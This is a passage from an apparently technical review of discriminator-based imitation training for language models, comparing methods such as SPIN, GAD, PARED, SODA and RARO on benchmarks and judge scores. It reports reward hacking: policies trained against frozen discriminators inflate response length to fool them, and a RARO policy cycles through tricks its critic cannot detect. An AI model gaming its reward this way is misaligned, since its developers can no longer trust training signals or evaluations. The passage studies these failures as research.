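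A discriminator that scores only complete sentences helps little at this stage, because it can easily reject all the generated ones. ScratchGAN's discriminator scored the text after every word and gave a reward of $2D-1$, which lies between −1 and 1. The change that helped most was using larger batches, of at least 512 sentences, to average out noise in the gradient. The researchers also regularised the discriminator so that it would not memorise the training text, and gave both networks pretrained word representations.

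"Training Language GANs from Scratch" measured how far ScratchGAN's output was from real text by converting sentences to vectors and comparing the means and covariances of the two sets. On news sentences, ScratchGAN's distance was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a SeqGAN-style system without pretraining. None of 50 training runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed, so a discriminator can train a text generator without mode collapse, even when the generator has no pretraining.

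ScratchGAN's generator was still far from a good language model. Its perplexity on real news was 154, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing each word from 154 equally likely ones, compared with 42 for likelihood training. One sentence it generated begins "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game". ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on the vector-based distance, but worse on a measure more sensitive to variety. The best setting for news also discounted later rewards heavily. When a word was rewarded, the next word's score counted at 23% of its full weight and the one after at 5%. This probably made learning less noisy, but it gave up most of the benefit of considering a word's later consequences.

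Sentence length caused an unexpected problem. The researchers expected a recurrent discriminator to easily detect sentences that were much too short or too long, yet the generator learned to avoid both extremes. Its sentence lengths matched the training data much better once they gave the discriminator each word's position. A discriminator may therefore rely too heavily on a simple difference, but it may also miss one that it could in principle represent.

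### A pretrained generator and a comparative discriminator

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) used pretrained models for both networks, so both started with broad knowledge of language. The generator was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a model for analysing text, with 125 million. The discriminator compared a human text with a generated one for the same prompt and estimated the probability that each was the human text, with the two probabilities adding up to 1. The generator's reward was the probability assigned to its text.

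Pretraining alone did not make adversarial training stable. When Wu and colleagues combined pretraining with SeqGAN's training procedure on a task of writing a sentence from three given words, training diverged and perplexity rose to 140, compared with 15 for their full method, TextGAIL. TextGAIL also failed without PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, or without human texts among the generator's training samples. These texts earned a fixed reward and made up 30% of the samples at first, so TextGAIL included something close to SFT. Replacing the comparative discriminator with an ordinary one didn't cause divergence, but BLEU fell from 16.2 to 13.7 and a measure of variety fell from 9.5 to 8.4.

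Pretraining helped the discriminator choose the sensible ending for a short story, a task on which it had not been trained. It was right 79% of the time, while a discriminator without pretraining was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Choosing the ending to which a likelihood-trained GPT-2 assigned the higher probability was right 70% of the time.

On tasks with prompts, TextGAIL did better than likelihood training across a temperature sweep. Human raters also preferred it, by 60% to 35% on the three-word task and 61% to 23% on story endings, with the rest undecided. On tasks without prompts, it did better in the sweep on image captions but not significantly better on news, and raters had no clear preference on either. Variety on the prompted tasks was measured as the share of distinct word sequences in outputs for the whole test set. This mostly reflects variety across prompts,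 not among answers to the same prompt.

TextGAIL was also far from indistinguishable. A newly trained classifier identified its story endings 77% of the time, compared with 94% for those of a model trained by maximum likelihood. But the test used only each model's most likely output. Even a policy that matched people exactly would be detectable in such a test, because people don't always give the most common answer.

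### Causes of failure that remain

The discriminators of 2016 were weak because they had to learn language from a small dataset. *Limitation Learning* (Kasmanoff and Zalkikar, 2025) shows the errors that can result, using a small film-dialogue model of the older kind. Its discriminator gave high scores to replies of a few words and a question mark, and to some random strings of words. Current discriminators start from large pretrained models, and in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) a single language model serves as both policy and discriminator. Large networks can still make such errors, but they should make fewer.

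Poor starting points are no longer a problem either, since today's policies write fluently before adversarial training begins. Larger batches, limited updates and baselines like the group average in GRPO have made noisy gradients manageable. SeqGAN's failures are therefore poor evidence that a discriminator can't improve a modern language model.

Training two networks against each other is still unstable. Damani and colleagues describe cycling and forgetting as common failures and take several precautions against them. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) applied GAIL to models with up to 3 billion parameters. They started from likelihood-trained checkpoints and added a likelihood term to keep training stable.

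Exposure bias persists in large models. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), they still accumulate errors as they generate text. Lowering the sampling temperature and training further after pretraining both counteract this, but they also make the text less varied. An adversarially trained model might therefore produce better long answers only because its output has become less varied, the same effect that misled researchers about the early generators.

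### Reporting quality together with variety

A researcher who finds that adversarial training improves answers should check whether the SFT model improves as much at a lower temperature. This control needs no further training. Some methods can still beat it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that rewarding varied answers produced a better quality-diversity curve than ordinary GRPO in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reports merged models that the original models could not match on both quality and diversity at any temperature.

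But temperature controls only some kinds of variety. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) finds that raising it doesn't reliably make a model cover more of what people write. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a higher temperature helped a model solve more programming problems within 100 attempts, but its working solutions were still more alike in structure than those of a model fine-tuned for variety. The choice of measure also matters, because self-BLEU didn't reflect the loss when Semeniuta and colleagues removed whole topics from a collection of real sentences. A temperature sweep that relied on self-BLEU alone could miss this kind of mode collapse, which is one reason Caccia and colleagues also tested how well a language model trained on the outputs predicted real text.

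For discriminator-style alignment, the plot of quality against variety should also include human answers, ideally several to each prompt. A model meant to pass for its demonstrators should match their quality and variety, whereas the early studies treated more of either as always better. In the news comparison, both LeakGAN and a likelihood-trained model sampled at a temperature of 0.8 had higher BLEU scores than real news and much more repetition. A discriminator that compared several of their sentences at once could use that repetition to identify them.

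## Fine-tuning experiments that copy a stronger model

Most experiments on discriminator-style alignment take their demonstrations from another language model, usually a stronger one. Such a model can answer hundreds of thousands of prompts cheaply, and researchers can score it on the same tests as its imitator. They call this distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the imitator as the student. Companies that sell access to a strong model often return only its text, without token probabilities. The student's developers then can't look up the probability the teacher gave a response, but a discriminator can still estimate the density ratio between the two models.

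### SPIN, a policy that is its own discriminator

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and others published in 2024, has no separate discriminator. It works in rounds. The current model $\pi_k$ writes a response $y'$ to each prompt, and training pairs it with the demonstrated response $y$. The new model $\pi$ then minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-d})$, where

$$d=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_k(y'\mid x)}.$$

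The loss falls when the new model raises the probability of the demonstration by a larger factor than it raises the probability of the old model's response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model, uses the same loss. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the better response.

The loss also determines where SPIN stops. Once $\pi_k$ matches the demonstrators, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so $d$ averages zero for any new model. Because the loss is convex, its average is then at least $\log 2$, which the unchanged model achieves. A model that has matched its demonstrations therefore learns nothing more from them, so the demonstrator ceiling applies here too.

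Li and colleagues showed in February 2026 that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation. The best policy under a KL penalty has a closed form, which can be solved for the reward that a given policy maximises. With the old model $\pi_k$ as the reference, a new policy $\pi$ implies a reward of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_k)$, up to a constant for each prompt. SPIN trains this reward to separate demonstrations from the old model's responses, as a discriminator would, and the same network is already the policy that maximises the reward under the KL penalty.

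Nothing limits the size of the implied reward. Each prompt has only one demonstration and one old response, so a large model can learn to separate nearly all the pairs and then keep lowering the loss by making $d$ larger. In the training logs of Li and colleagues, the size of SPIN's gradients started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001. Their alternative trains the reward towards $+1/c$ for demonstrations and $-1/c$ for old responses, where $c$ is a constant the developer chooses. Leaving aside a further penalty on large changes, the ideal reward is then $(2D-1)/c$, which has the same shape as ScratchGAN's. For a response that is 1,000 times as likely under the demonstrators as under the old model, SPIN's ideal reward is 6.9, while the bounded reward is at most $1/c$. With the bounded reward, gradients mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

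They fine-tuned three models on 50,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset that ChatGPT generated, and gave them four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The average scores were as follows.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | SPIN, three rounds | Bounded reward, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

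SPIN did about as well as SFT, and the bounded reward scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model that may have been stronger than the 2023 chatbot it was copying. Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model's answers came to resemble ChatGPT's.

### GAD and the student that seemed to surpass its teacher

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Chi and colleagues trained a separate discriminator. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and 200,000 prompts from conversations on a public chatbot site. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an added output that gives one score $s$ to a prompt and a complete response. It minimises

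$$-\log\sigma\left(s(x,y_{\text{teacher}})-s(x,y_{\text{student}})\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap into a probability. During one warm-up pass over the data, the student trains by SFT while the discriminator learns to separate the two models' responses. Two adversarial passes follow. The student writes eight responses to each prompt for GRPO, and the discriminator trains on all eight, each paired with the teacher's answer.

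GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table shows scores on 500 held-out prompts, with the average response length in tokens in brackets.

| Student | Untrained | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
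| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 (334) | 47.6 (329) | 48.1 (372) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |
| Teacher, GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 (329) | | |

GAD beat SFT for every student, and again on three other sets of prompts. Human annotators also preferred its responses to the SFT models'. The 14B student scored 52.1 and its teacher 51.7. The student looks like it exceeded the demonstrator ceiling, though Ye and colleagues more cautiously call the two comparable.

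This result is weak evidence that the student overtook its teacher. The untrained student, a small open model, already scored 50.0, only 1.7 points below the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. If GPT-4o gave its own answers 8 out of 10, the untrained student would have earned about 8.0, the teacher 8.6 and the trained student 8.7. On another set of prompts, the untrained student scored 50.0 and the teacher 49.9, so a higher score on this measure can't establish that training put the student ahead. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its GPT-4o score, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The annotators never compared the student with the teacher.

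Length may account for part of the score. The 14B student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's, and GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail when rating them. On a set of prompts that the teacher answered in about 149 tokens, the student used 263. A student indistinguishable from its teacher would not differ this much in length, which is easy to measure.

The ceiling is informative only when the student closely matches the teacher. When Ma and colleagues re-ran GAD with a 7B student, the discriminator picked out the teacher's response from a pair an average of 89% of the time during training. If it were equally accurate on new prompts, the ceiling on the difference between the two models' average rewards would be at least 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out very little. Some of that accuracy may come from memorising the teacher's answers, since training uses the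 same ones more than once.

Ye and colleagues varied several parts of the training method. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below SFT. The 3B student scored 48.9 with the paired loss and 47.9 with an ordinary classification loss. Larger discriminators did no better. The 3B student scored 47.8 with a 7B discriminator, and the 7B student scored 50.5 with a 14B one. Ye and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator need to be balanced. Yudkowsky argued for a discriminator at least as smart as the policy because he was concerned about flaws that a weak one would overlook. A judge such as GPT-4o may overlook them too, so these scores may not settle the apparent conflict with his argument.

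They also ran a small simulation of mode-seeking. The teacher's distribution over ten possible outputs had several separate peaks, while the student could represent only one bell-shaped peak. After SFT, the student spread its probability over all the outputs, including those between the peaks. After GAD, it concentrated on a part of the teacher's distribution that it could reproduce. The theory predicts this for a reward that reduces reverse KL when the student is too limited to match its teacher. Ye and colleagues suggest that the same behaviour explains GAD's advantage in language models. But they measured the language models' quality, length and overlap with the teacher's wording, none of which shows how many kinds of answer a model still gives to one prompt.

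### A discriminator with eight inputs

Wiliński and colleagues gave their discriminator much less information. Their method, PARED, published in July 2026, reduces each response to eight numbers: ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness from a fixed judge model, the shares of five automatically identified topics, and its length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, with a separate discriminator for each audience. A different judge model compared each trained model's responses with the untrained model's, presenting each pair in both orders. The table shows the share of comparisons won, excluding ties.

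| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO on fixed pairs | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, PARED's discriminator improved on SFT, while maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings made the SFT model worse. For Gemma, maximising the ratings worked much better than PARED. Learning how the demonstrators combine helpfulness with other properties is therefore not always better than pursuing helpfulness and harmlessness directly. PARED improved more on SFT when data were scarce. With 500 demonstrations, Qwen won 57.9% of comparisons after SFT alone and 65.5% after SFT and PARED.

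It is less clear that PARED improved Qwen by making it a better imitator. Wiliński and colleagues measured how far the model's responses were from the demonstrations on the eight features the discriminator received. When training started from the untrained model, this distance fell by 69%. When it started from the SFT model, the distance roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the win rate rose from 79.0% to 85.8%. Much of the change was in length, so a judge that prefers longer answers could account for some of the higher win rate. None of the comparisons included the GPT-5.1 demonstrations, so the results don't show how well the demonstrator would score.

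### Frozen and online discriminators

Both groups tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on the student's responses after warm-up, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student's responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

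Wiliński and colleagues traced the same failure in more detail, because each of their discriminator's weights belongs to a named feature. When they trained Qwen against a frozen discriminator, starting from the SFT model, average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. For adults, that growth alone would raise the discriminator's odds that a response was a demonstration about 11-fold, not counting length's interactions with other features. The sign of the reward cannot explain the growth, because each response receives a single reward.

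They tracked the exploitation with AUC, the probability that the discriminator scores a randomly chosen demonstration higher than a randomly chosen model response. An AUC of 0.5 means the discriminator can't separate the two. Under the frozen discriminator, AUC fell to 0.076, so the model's long responses outscored real demonstrations about 92% of the time. With online retraining, AUC ended near 0.54 and response length near 648 tokens.

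The failure appeared only after SFT, when the discriminator had almost no differences to detect and its initial AUC was 0.52. In theory, a discriminator trained so close to a match consists largely of estimation error. This one scored longer responses higher even though the SFT model's responses were already longer than the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. The discriminator trained against the untrained model had real differences to learn, with an initial AUC of 0.83, and freezing it caused no comparable growth in length. A developer who wants to freeze a discriminator should therefore train it before the policy comes close to its demonstrators.

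Removing length from the features worked almost as well as retraining.

| Features and starting point | Frozen: wins against untrained model | Online: wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, from SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All eight, from the untrained model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Length removed, from SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Length removed, from the untrained model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Online retraining therefore matters most when the discriminator has access to a shortcut that the policy can exploit. If the discriminator uses only eight chosen features, a developer can find the shortcut and delete it. Raw text contains far too many possible shortcuts for a developer to do this, so retraining is much harder to avoid in a method like GAD, whose discriminator reads raw text.

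Retraining also limited the growth in length, but in both studies the final model still wrote more than its demonstrator. Ye and colleagues reported only checkpoints whose output length fell in an acceptable range, so their table may understate how far length can drift.

### Telling sources apart and choosing better answers

Wiliński and colleagues tested whether a discriminator that recognises a strong model's work also recognises good work. They did not train the policy for this test. They fitted discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. The discriminators did well on held-out data, with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. They then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each new prompt, picked the one with the highest score, and compared it with another of the 16 chosen at random.

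The selected answer won only 58% of the decided comparisons. For adults it won 54%, which is within the range of chance. Wiliński and colleagues point out that the 16 answers were often alike, which left little to choose between. The difference between the two tasks probably matters too. A discriminator can separate two models by any trait that only one of them has, but that trait does not help to rank answers from a single model if all of the answers have it or none do.

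One of their controls supports this reading. GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.88 when the two sets came from different models. Much of the original accuracy therefore reflected differences between the models rather than the behaviour the instructions asked for. Those differences could include quality as well as style, but a high AUC is poor evidence that a score can pick out better answers.

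### Keeping earlier responses as negatives

Ma and colleagues kept the discriminator online but added their pool of earlier responses to its training to guard against cycling. Their experiments are the most careful re-run of GAD, with two students, three random seeds for each, and three judge models instead of one. The scores below are averages over four sets of prompts, and 50 again means parity with a reference answer.

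| Student | Judge | Untrained | SFT | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

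GAD's advantage over SFT ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. Two of the judges also scored every student well below parity, whereas GPT-4o had scored the same two students at 50 or above after GAD. Claims that a small student matches a frontier model evidently depend a good deal on the judge.

Persistent negatives added 1 to 2 points to GAD's scores. The gain appeared in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, although these share prompts and responses and so are not independent tests. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to a steadier discriminator, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker. The number of episodes in which the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance dropped from six to one, but this result comes from a single run of 748 updates, and average accuracy barely changed, from 89% to 90%.

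Scoring the same responses with both final discriminators is more informative. Their rankings of eight answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.80. Both discriminators learned from the same teacher and differed mainly in which student responses they trained on as negatives, so their imperfect agreement is some direct evidence from language models that the learned reward depends on the negatives.

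### Fixed pairs in place of a discriminator

Training a second large network alongside the student takes a lot of compute, and the gains over SFT are modest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SODA* that a discriminator is unnecessary when the teacher is much better than the student. They pair the teacher's response to each prompt with one collected from the student before any training. After an SFT warm-up, they apply DPO once to these fixed pairs, always treating the teacher's response as the better one.

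SODA matched or beat GAD's scores in 15 of 16 combinations of student and prompt set, by 0.9 points on average. For a 7B student on eight GPUs, SODA took about 4 hours and GAD took 40, and SODA used 27% less memory. The savings in time and memory are too large to dispute, but the improvement in quality is less certain. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from its original paper instead of re-running it. Their students also had a longer warm-up and always chose the most likely token when generating test answers, while GAD's students sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Either difference could change the scores by a point.

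Wiliński and colleagues made a closer comparison by running DPO on fixed pairs and evaluating it with the same judge as PARED. For Qwen, DPO after SFT won 82.0% of comparisons and PARED won 85.8%, with overlapping margins of error. PARED's lead was larger for Gemma, but the rejected responses in Gemma's DPO pairs came from Qwen. Chen and colleagues found that taking rejected responses from a different student lowers the score by about a point on their scale, so the Gemma comparison is unfair to DPO. Together, these results suggest that fixed pairs capture most of the quality gain with a small fraction of the resources.

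SODA succeeds where frozen discriminators fail, even though its negatives never change either, because the student generates no text during SODA's main training phase. A policy trained by GRPO keeps sampling new responses and is rewarded for any that exploit an error in the frozen score. DPO only adjusts the probabilities of texts already in the dataset, so it doesn't search for such errors.

SODA also has a different target from adversarial imitation. Let $q_0$ be the original student and $q_w$ the student after warm-up. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the solution to its loss is

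$$q_{\text{SODA}}(y\mid x)\propto q_w(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{q_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Chen and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose the teacher uses bullet points in 60% of answers and the original student in 40%, and the warm-up has already brought the student to 60%. The ideal solution would use them in 99.98% of answers. One pass of training stops far short of this, but it pushes in that direction even after the student has matched the teacher. The demonstrator ceiling does not apply to such a method. If the teacher is better than the student, going past the teacher may improve quality, but it will also exaggerate the teacher's habits.

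This could help explain why an 8B student trained with SODA outscored GPT-5-Chat on all four prompt sets, although the weaknesses of the GPT-4o score could explain it equally well. It also suggests another reading of an experiment in which Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed negatives with fresh student responses partway through training. A 3B student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they made the switch. They infer that the later responses were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. But fresh negatives would also weaken the push past the teacher, so the student might have imitated the teacher more closely even though its score fell.

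Chen and colleagues restrict their claim to small students, because a large student's responses may be as good as the teacher's. The assumption that the teacher's responses are better would often be false for a capable model trained on ordinary people's answers.

### A teacher that grades

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with a list of written criteria. For each problem, the teacher model receives four of its own answers and eight attempts by the student, then writes 4 to 12 weighted yes-or-no criteria. A typical criterion is that the argument is coherent from step to step. The teacher then checks each attempt against the list without being told which model wrote the attempt, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward for GRPO.

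They trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and tested it, with extended reasoning switched off, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. They also ran GAD and several reduced versions of their own method.

| Source of the reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 24.2% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% |
| Criteria written from the student's attempts and one teacher answer | 47.1% |
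| Criteria written from the problem alone | 60.8% |
| Criteria written from the student's attempts alone | 62.3% |
| One overall score from the teacher, no criteria | 62.5% |
| Criteria written from the student's attempts and four teacher answers | 65.0% |

GAD's poor result is the strongest evidence here against relying on a discriminator. Hong and colleagues suggest that the student's outputs were initially so different from the teacher's that the discriminator could easily tell them apart and gave all the student's attempts similarly low scores. GRPO would then have little reliable signal about which attempts were better. The discriminator may also have been unable to check the work it was judging, since in GAD's design it starts as a copy of the student.

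But the other rows show that most of the improvement came from grading and very little from demonstrations. Grading against criteria written without any teacher answers raised the student's score from 24.2% to 60.8%, and grading with a single overall score did slightly better. These versions use GPT-5.2 as an imperfect verifier, so the comparison with GAD is uneven. GAD learns only from what the teacher wrote, while the graded student receives the teacher's assessment of the student's answers. With extended reasoning switched on, the untrained student scored 70.4%, so the training may largely have recovered an ability the model already had.

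The row with one teacher answer is a good example of misimitation. Adding a single demonstration to the student's attempts lowered the result from 62.3% to 47.1%. Hong and colleagues explain that criteria based on one answer can include that answer's route to the solution, and so penalise valid alternatives. With four answers, the criteria can be based on what the routes have in common. GAD has one teacher answer for each prompt, so its discriminator has similar difficulty separating what was essential to that answer from what was incidental.

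In a further test with a different teacher, Hong and colleagues checked whether the teacher's token probabilities could identify correct work. They measured how often a correct attempt scored higher than an incorrect one in a fixed pool of student attempts. Scores based on the criteria ranked the correct attempt higher 90% of the time. Scores based on the likelihood the teacher gave to each attempt did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. As training on the criteria continued, the student's accuracy rose while its choice of tokens became less like the teacher's. Evidently, a student can get better at solving mathematics problems while sounding less like a good solver, and a perfect discriminator would penalise it for this drift.

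With extended reasoning on, the graded student scored 68.8% on the 2025 edition of the test, and its teacher scored 67.1%. This is a second apparent case of a student surpassing its teacher, but the gap is only 8 of 480 attempts, and the student had already scored 59.6% before training. Even a larger gap would not contradict the demonstrator ceiling, because grading gave the student a second source of reward.

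Neither SODA nor the graded method shows that a discriminator is unnecessary when the aim is to make the student indistinguishable from its teacher. Both groups measured quality or correctness, and neither tested how easily a classifier could tell the finished student from its teacher. Grading also requires a teacher that can assess the student's new attempts throughout training, which people can't do if they have left only a fixed set of answers. If a language model wrote criteria from those answers and graded in their place, the student would learn the model's standards as well as theirs.

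## Fine-tuning experiments that copy human and expert answers

When a model is trained to copy people from a fixed set of answers and no teacher grades its attempts, its reward has to come from those answers alone.

### Early comparisons with likelihood training

In 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues compared likelihood training with two other ways of imitating reference texts. They used news summaries and school mathematics problems, and T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. One of the alternatives was GAIL. The other, IQLearn, has no discriminator. It uses the formula of Cao and colleagues to work out the reward $r(s,a)$ that a policy implies for adding the token $a$ to an unfinished text $s$, given the values of the text before and after. The version that Wulfmeier and colleagues used minimises, over the demonstrations,

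$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\,r(s,a)^2\right].$$

The first term is the SFT objective. The second keeps the implied rewards small, which ties a token's probability to the value of the text that follows it. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives SFT. The average runs only over demonstrations, so the basic version doesn't have to generate any text.

Both alternatives did slightly better than likelihood training, most clearly in mathematics, and IQLearn's outputs overlapped less with one another, as measured by self-BLEU, which can miss the loss of whole topics. IQLearn helped more with small datasets and long answers, as one would expect if compounding errors were part of the problem. But adding the model's own samples to IQLearn's training increased variety while barely raising accuracy on the mathematics problems. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that accuracy barely rose because a language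 model can't take back a token. In a toy task, learning from its own runs raised an agent's success rate by more than 11% when the agent could return from a wrong turn, and made much less difference when it couldn't.

GAIL was hard to use, and very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2, a more recent model. It also gave a reward for every token, which caused the same bias that Kostrikov and colleagues had found in robots. When the rewards were positive, the summariser often wrote until it hit the length limit. Adding a likelihood term to the loss helped correct this.

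Wulfmeier and colleagues also found that IQLearn's implied reward had a rank correlation as high as 0.65 with word overlap between generated and reference summaries, but only 0.17 with the correctness of mathematics answers. They point out that correctness depends only on the final number, a small part of the text that the reward covers.

### Reasoning that nobody demonstrated

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) compared only the final answers. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic, a discriminator that reasons in words, receives that answer next to an expert's, without the policy's reasoning, and picks one of the two or declares a tie. The rewards for mathematics were as follows.

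| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic with an 80% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.8 by choosing an answer and 0.55 by declaring a tie, so it should declare a tie only when its chance of being right is below 55%. The expert's answer to a mathematics problem is usually a single number or expression, and a policy that solves the problem often writes the same one. When the two answers match, no critic can do better than chance, so the best verdict is a tie, which gives the policy a reward of 0.6. If the policy is wrong and the critic finds the error, the policy gets no reward, so on problems like these the critic tells the two answers apart by checking which is right.

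The policy's reward depends only on its final answer, so training strengthens whatever reasoning leads to a rewarded answer. In the version of Countdown used in one test, the model combines four numbers to make 24. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, the trained model worked through 19 failed attempts before it reached 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). It had not learned to search like this from the demonstrations. A model trained with SFT on the same answers gave an expression almost at once, and its accuracy stayed at 40.7% when its token limit was raised from 256 to 4,096. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3% over the same range.

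The table compares the methods at a limit of 2,048 tokens. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems, and all the models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Task and model size | Untrained | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
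| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that a verifier produced on Countdown, and between 55% and 60% on DeepMath. Much of the difference is probably because DeepMath answers are harder to check. Checking a Countdown expression takes only arithmetic, but checking the value of an integral may mean working it out again, as the critic does in one published example.

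The model stayed below the demonstrator ceiling in these experiments. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers, and Cai and colleagues dropped every puzzle it failed to solve. DeepMath supplies reference answers, so a perfect imitator would score close to 100% on both. The model learned reasoning that the demonstrations lacked, but used it to reach the same answers as the experts, and did so less often than they did.

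### What the critic needs

Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the first two changes may not matter much. The last two returned accuracy to the level of SFT. A critic that couldn't reason declared a tie every time, so the policy got the same reward for every answer.

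The replay buffer stores all the policy's earlier answers, and half of the critic's comparisons come from it. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and this critic, too, eventually labeled every comparison a tie. Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic could no longer detect. This is a clearer case of the cycling that Goodfellow described than the occasional dips in accuracy that Ma and colleagues found when they copied GPT-5 Chat.

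The critic was lenient even in the full method. It called about 70% of comparisons a tie, while the finished model answered only 41% of test questions correctly. If accuracy in training was similar, many ties must have involved a wrong answer, which received the same reward of 0.6 as a right one. This would help explain the gap between RARO and training with a verifier on DeepMath.

### Poems and the limits of the critic

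Cai and colleagues also trained models on about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each poem, then judged whether the model's poem or the original was better. A perfect imitator would win about half of these comparisons. The 7B model won 25.0% after RARO, 5.9% after SFT and 1.2% before this training.

Correct numerical answers match the expert's exactly, but good poems always differ, so the critic can always look for a difference, even one that may have nothing to do with quality. The tie rule also stops helping for poetry, because Cai and colleagues set the critic's reward for a tie at 0.5, the average reward for guessing. Declaring a tie therefore never has a higher expected reward than choosing. Both roles' rewards fluctuated during training, although quality rose overall.

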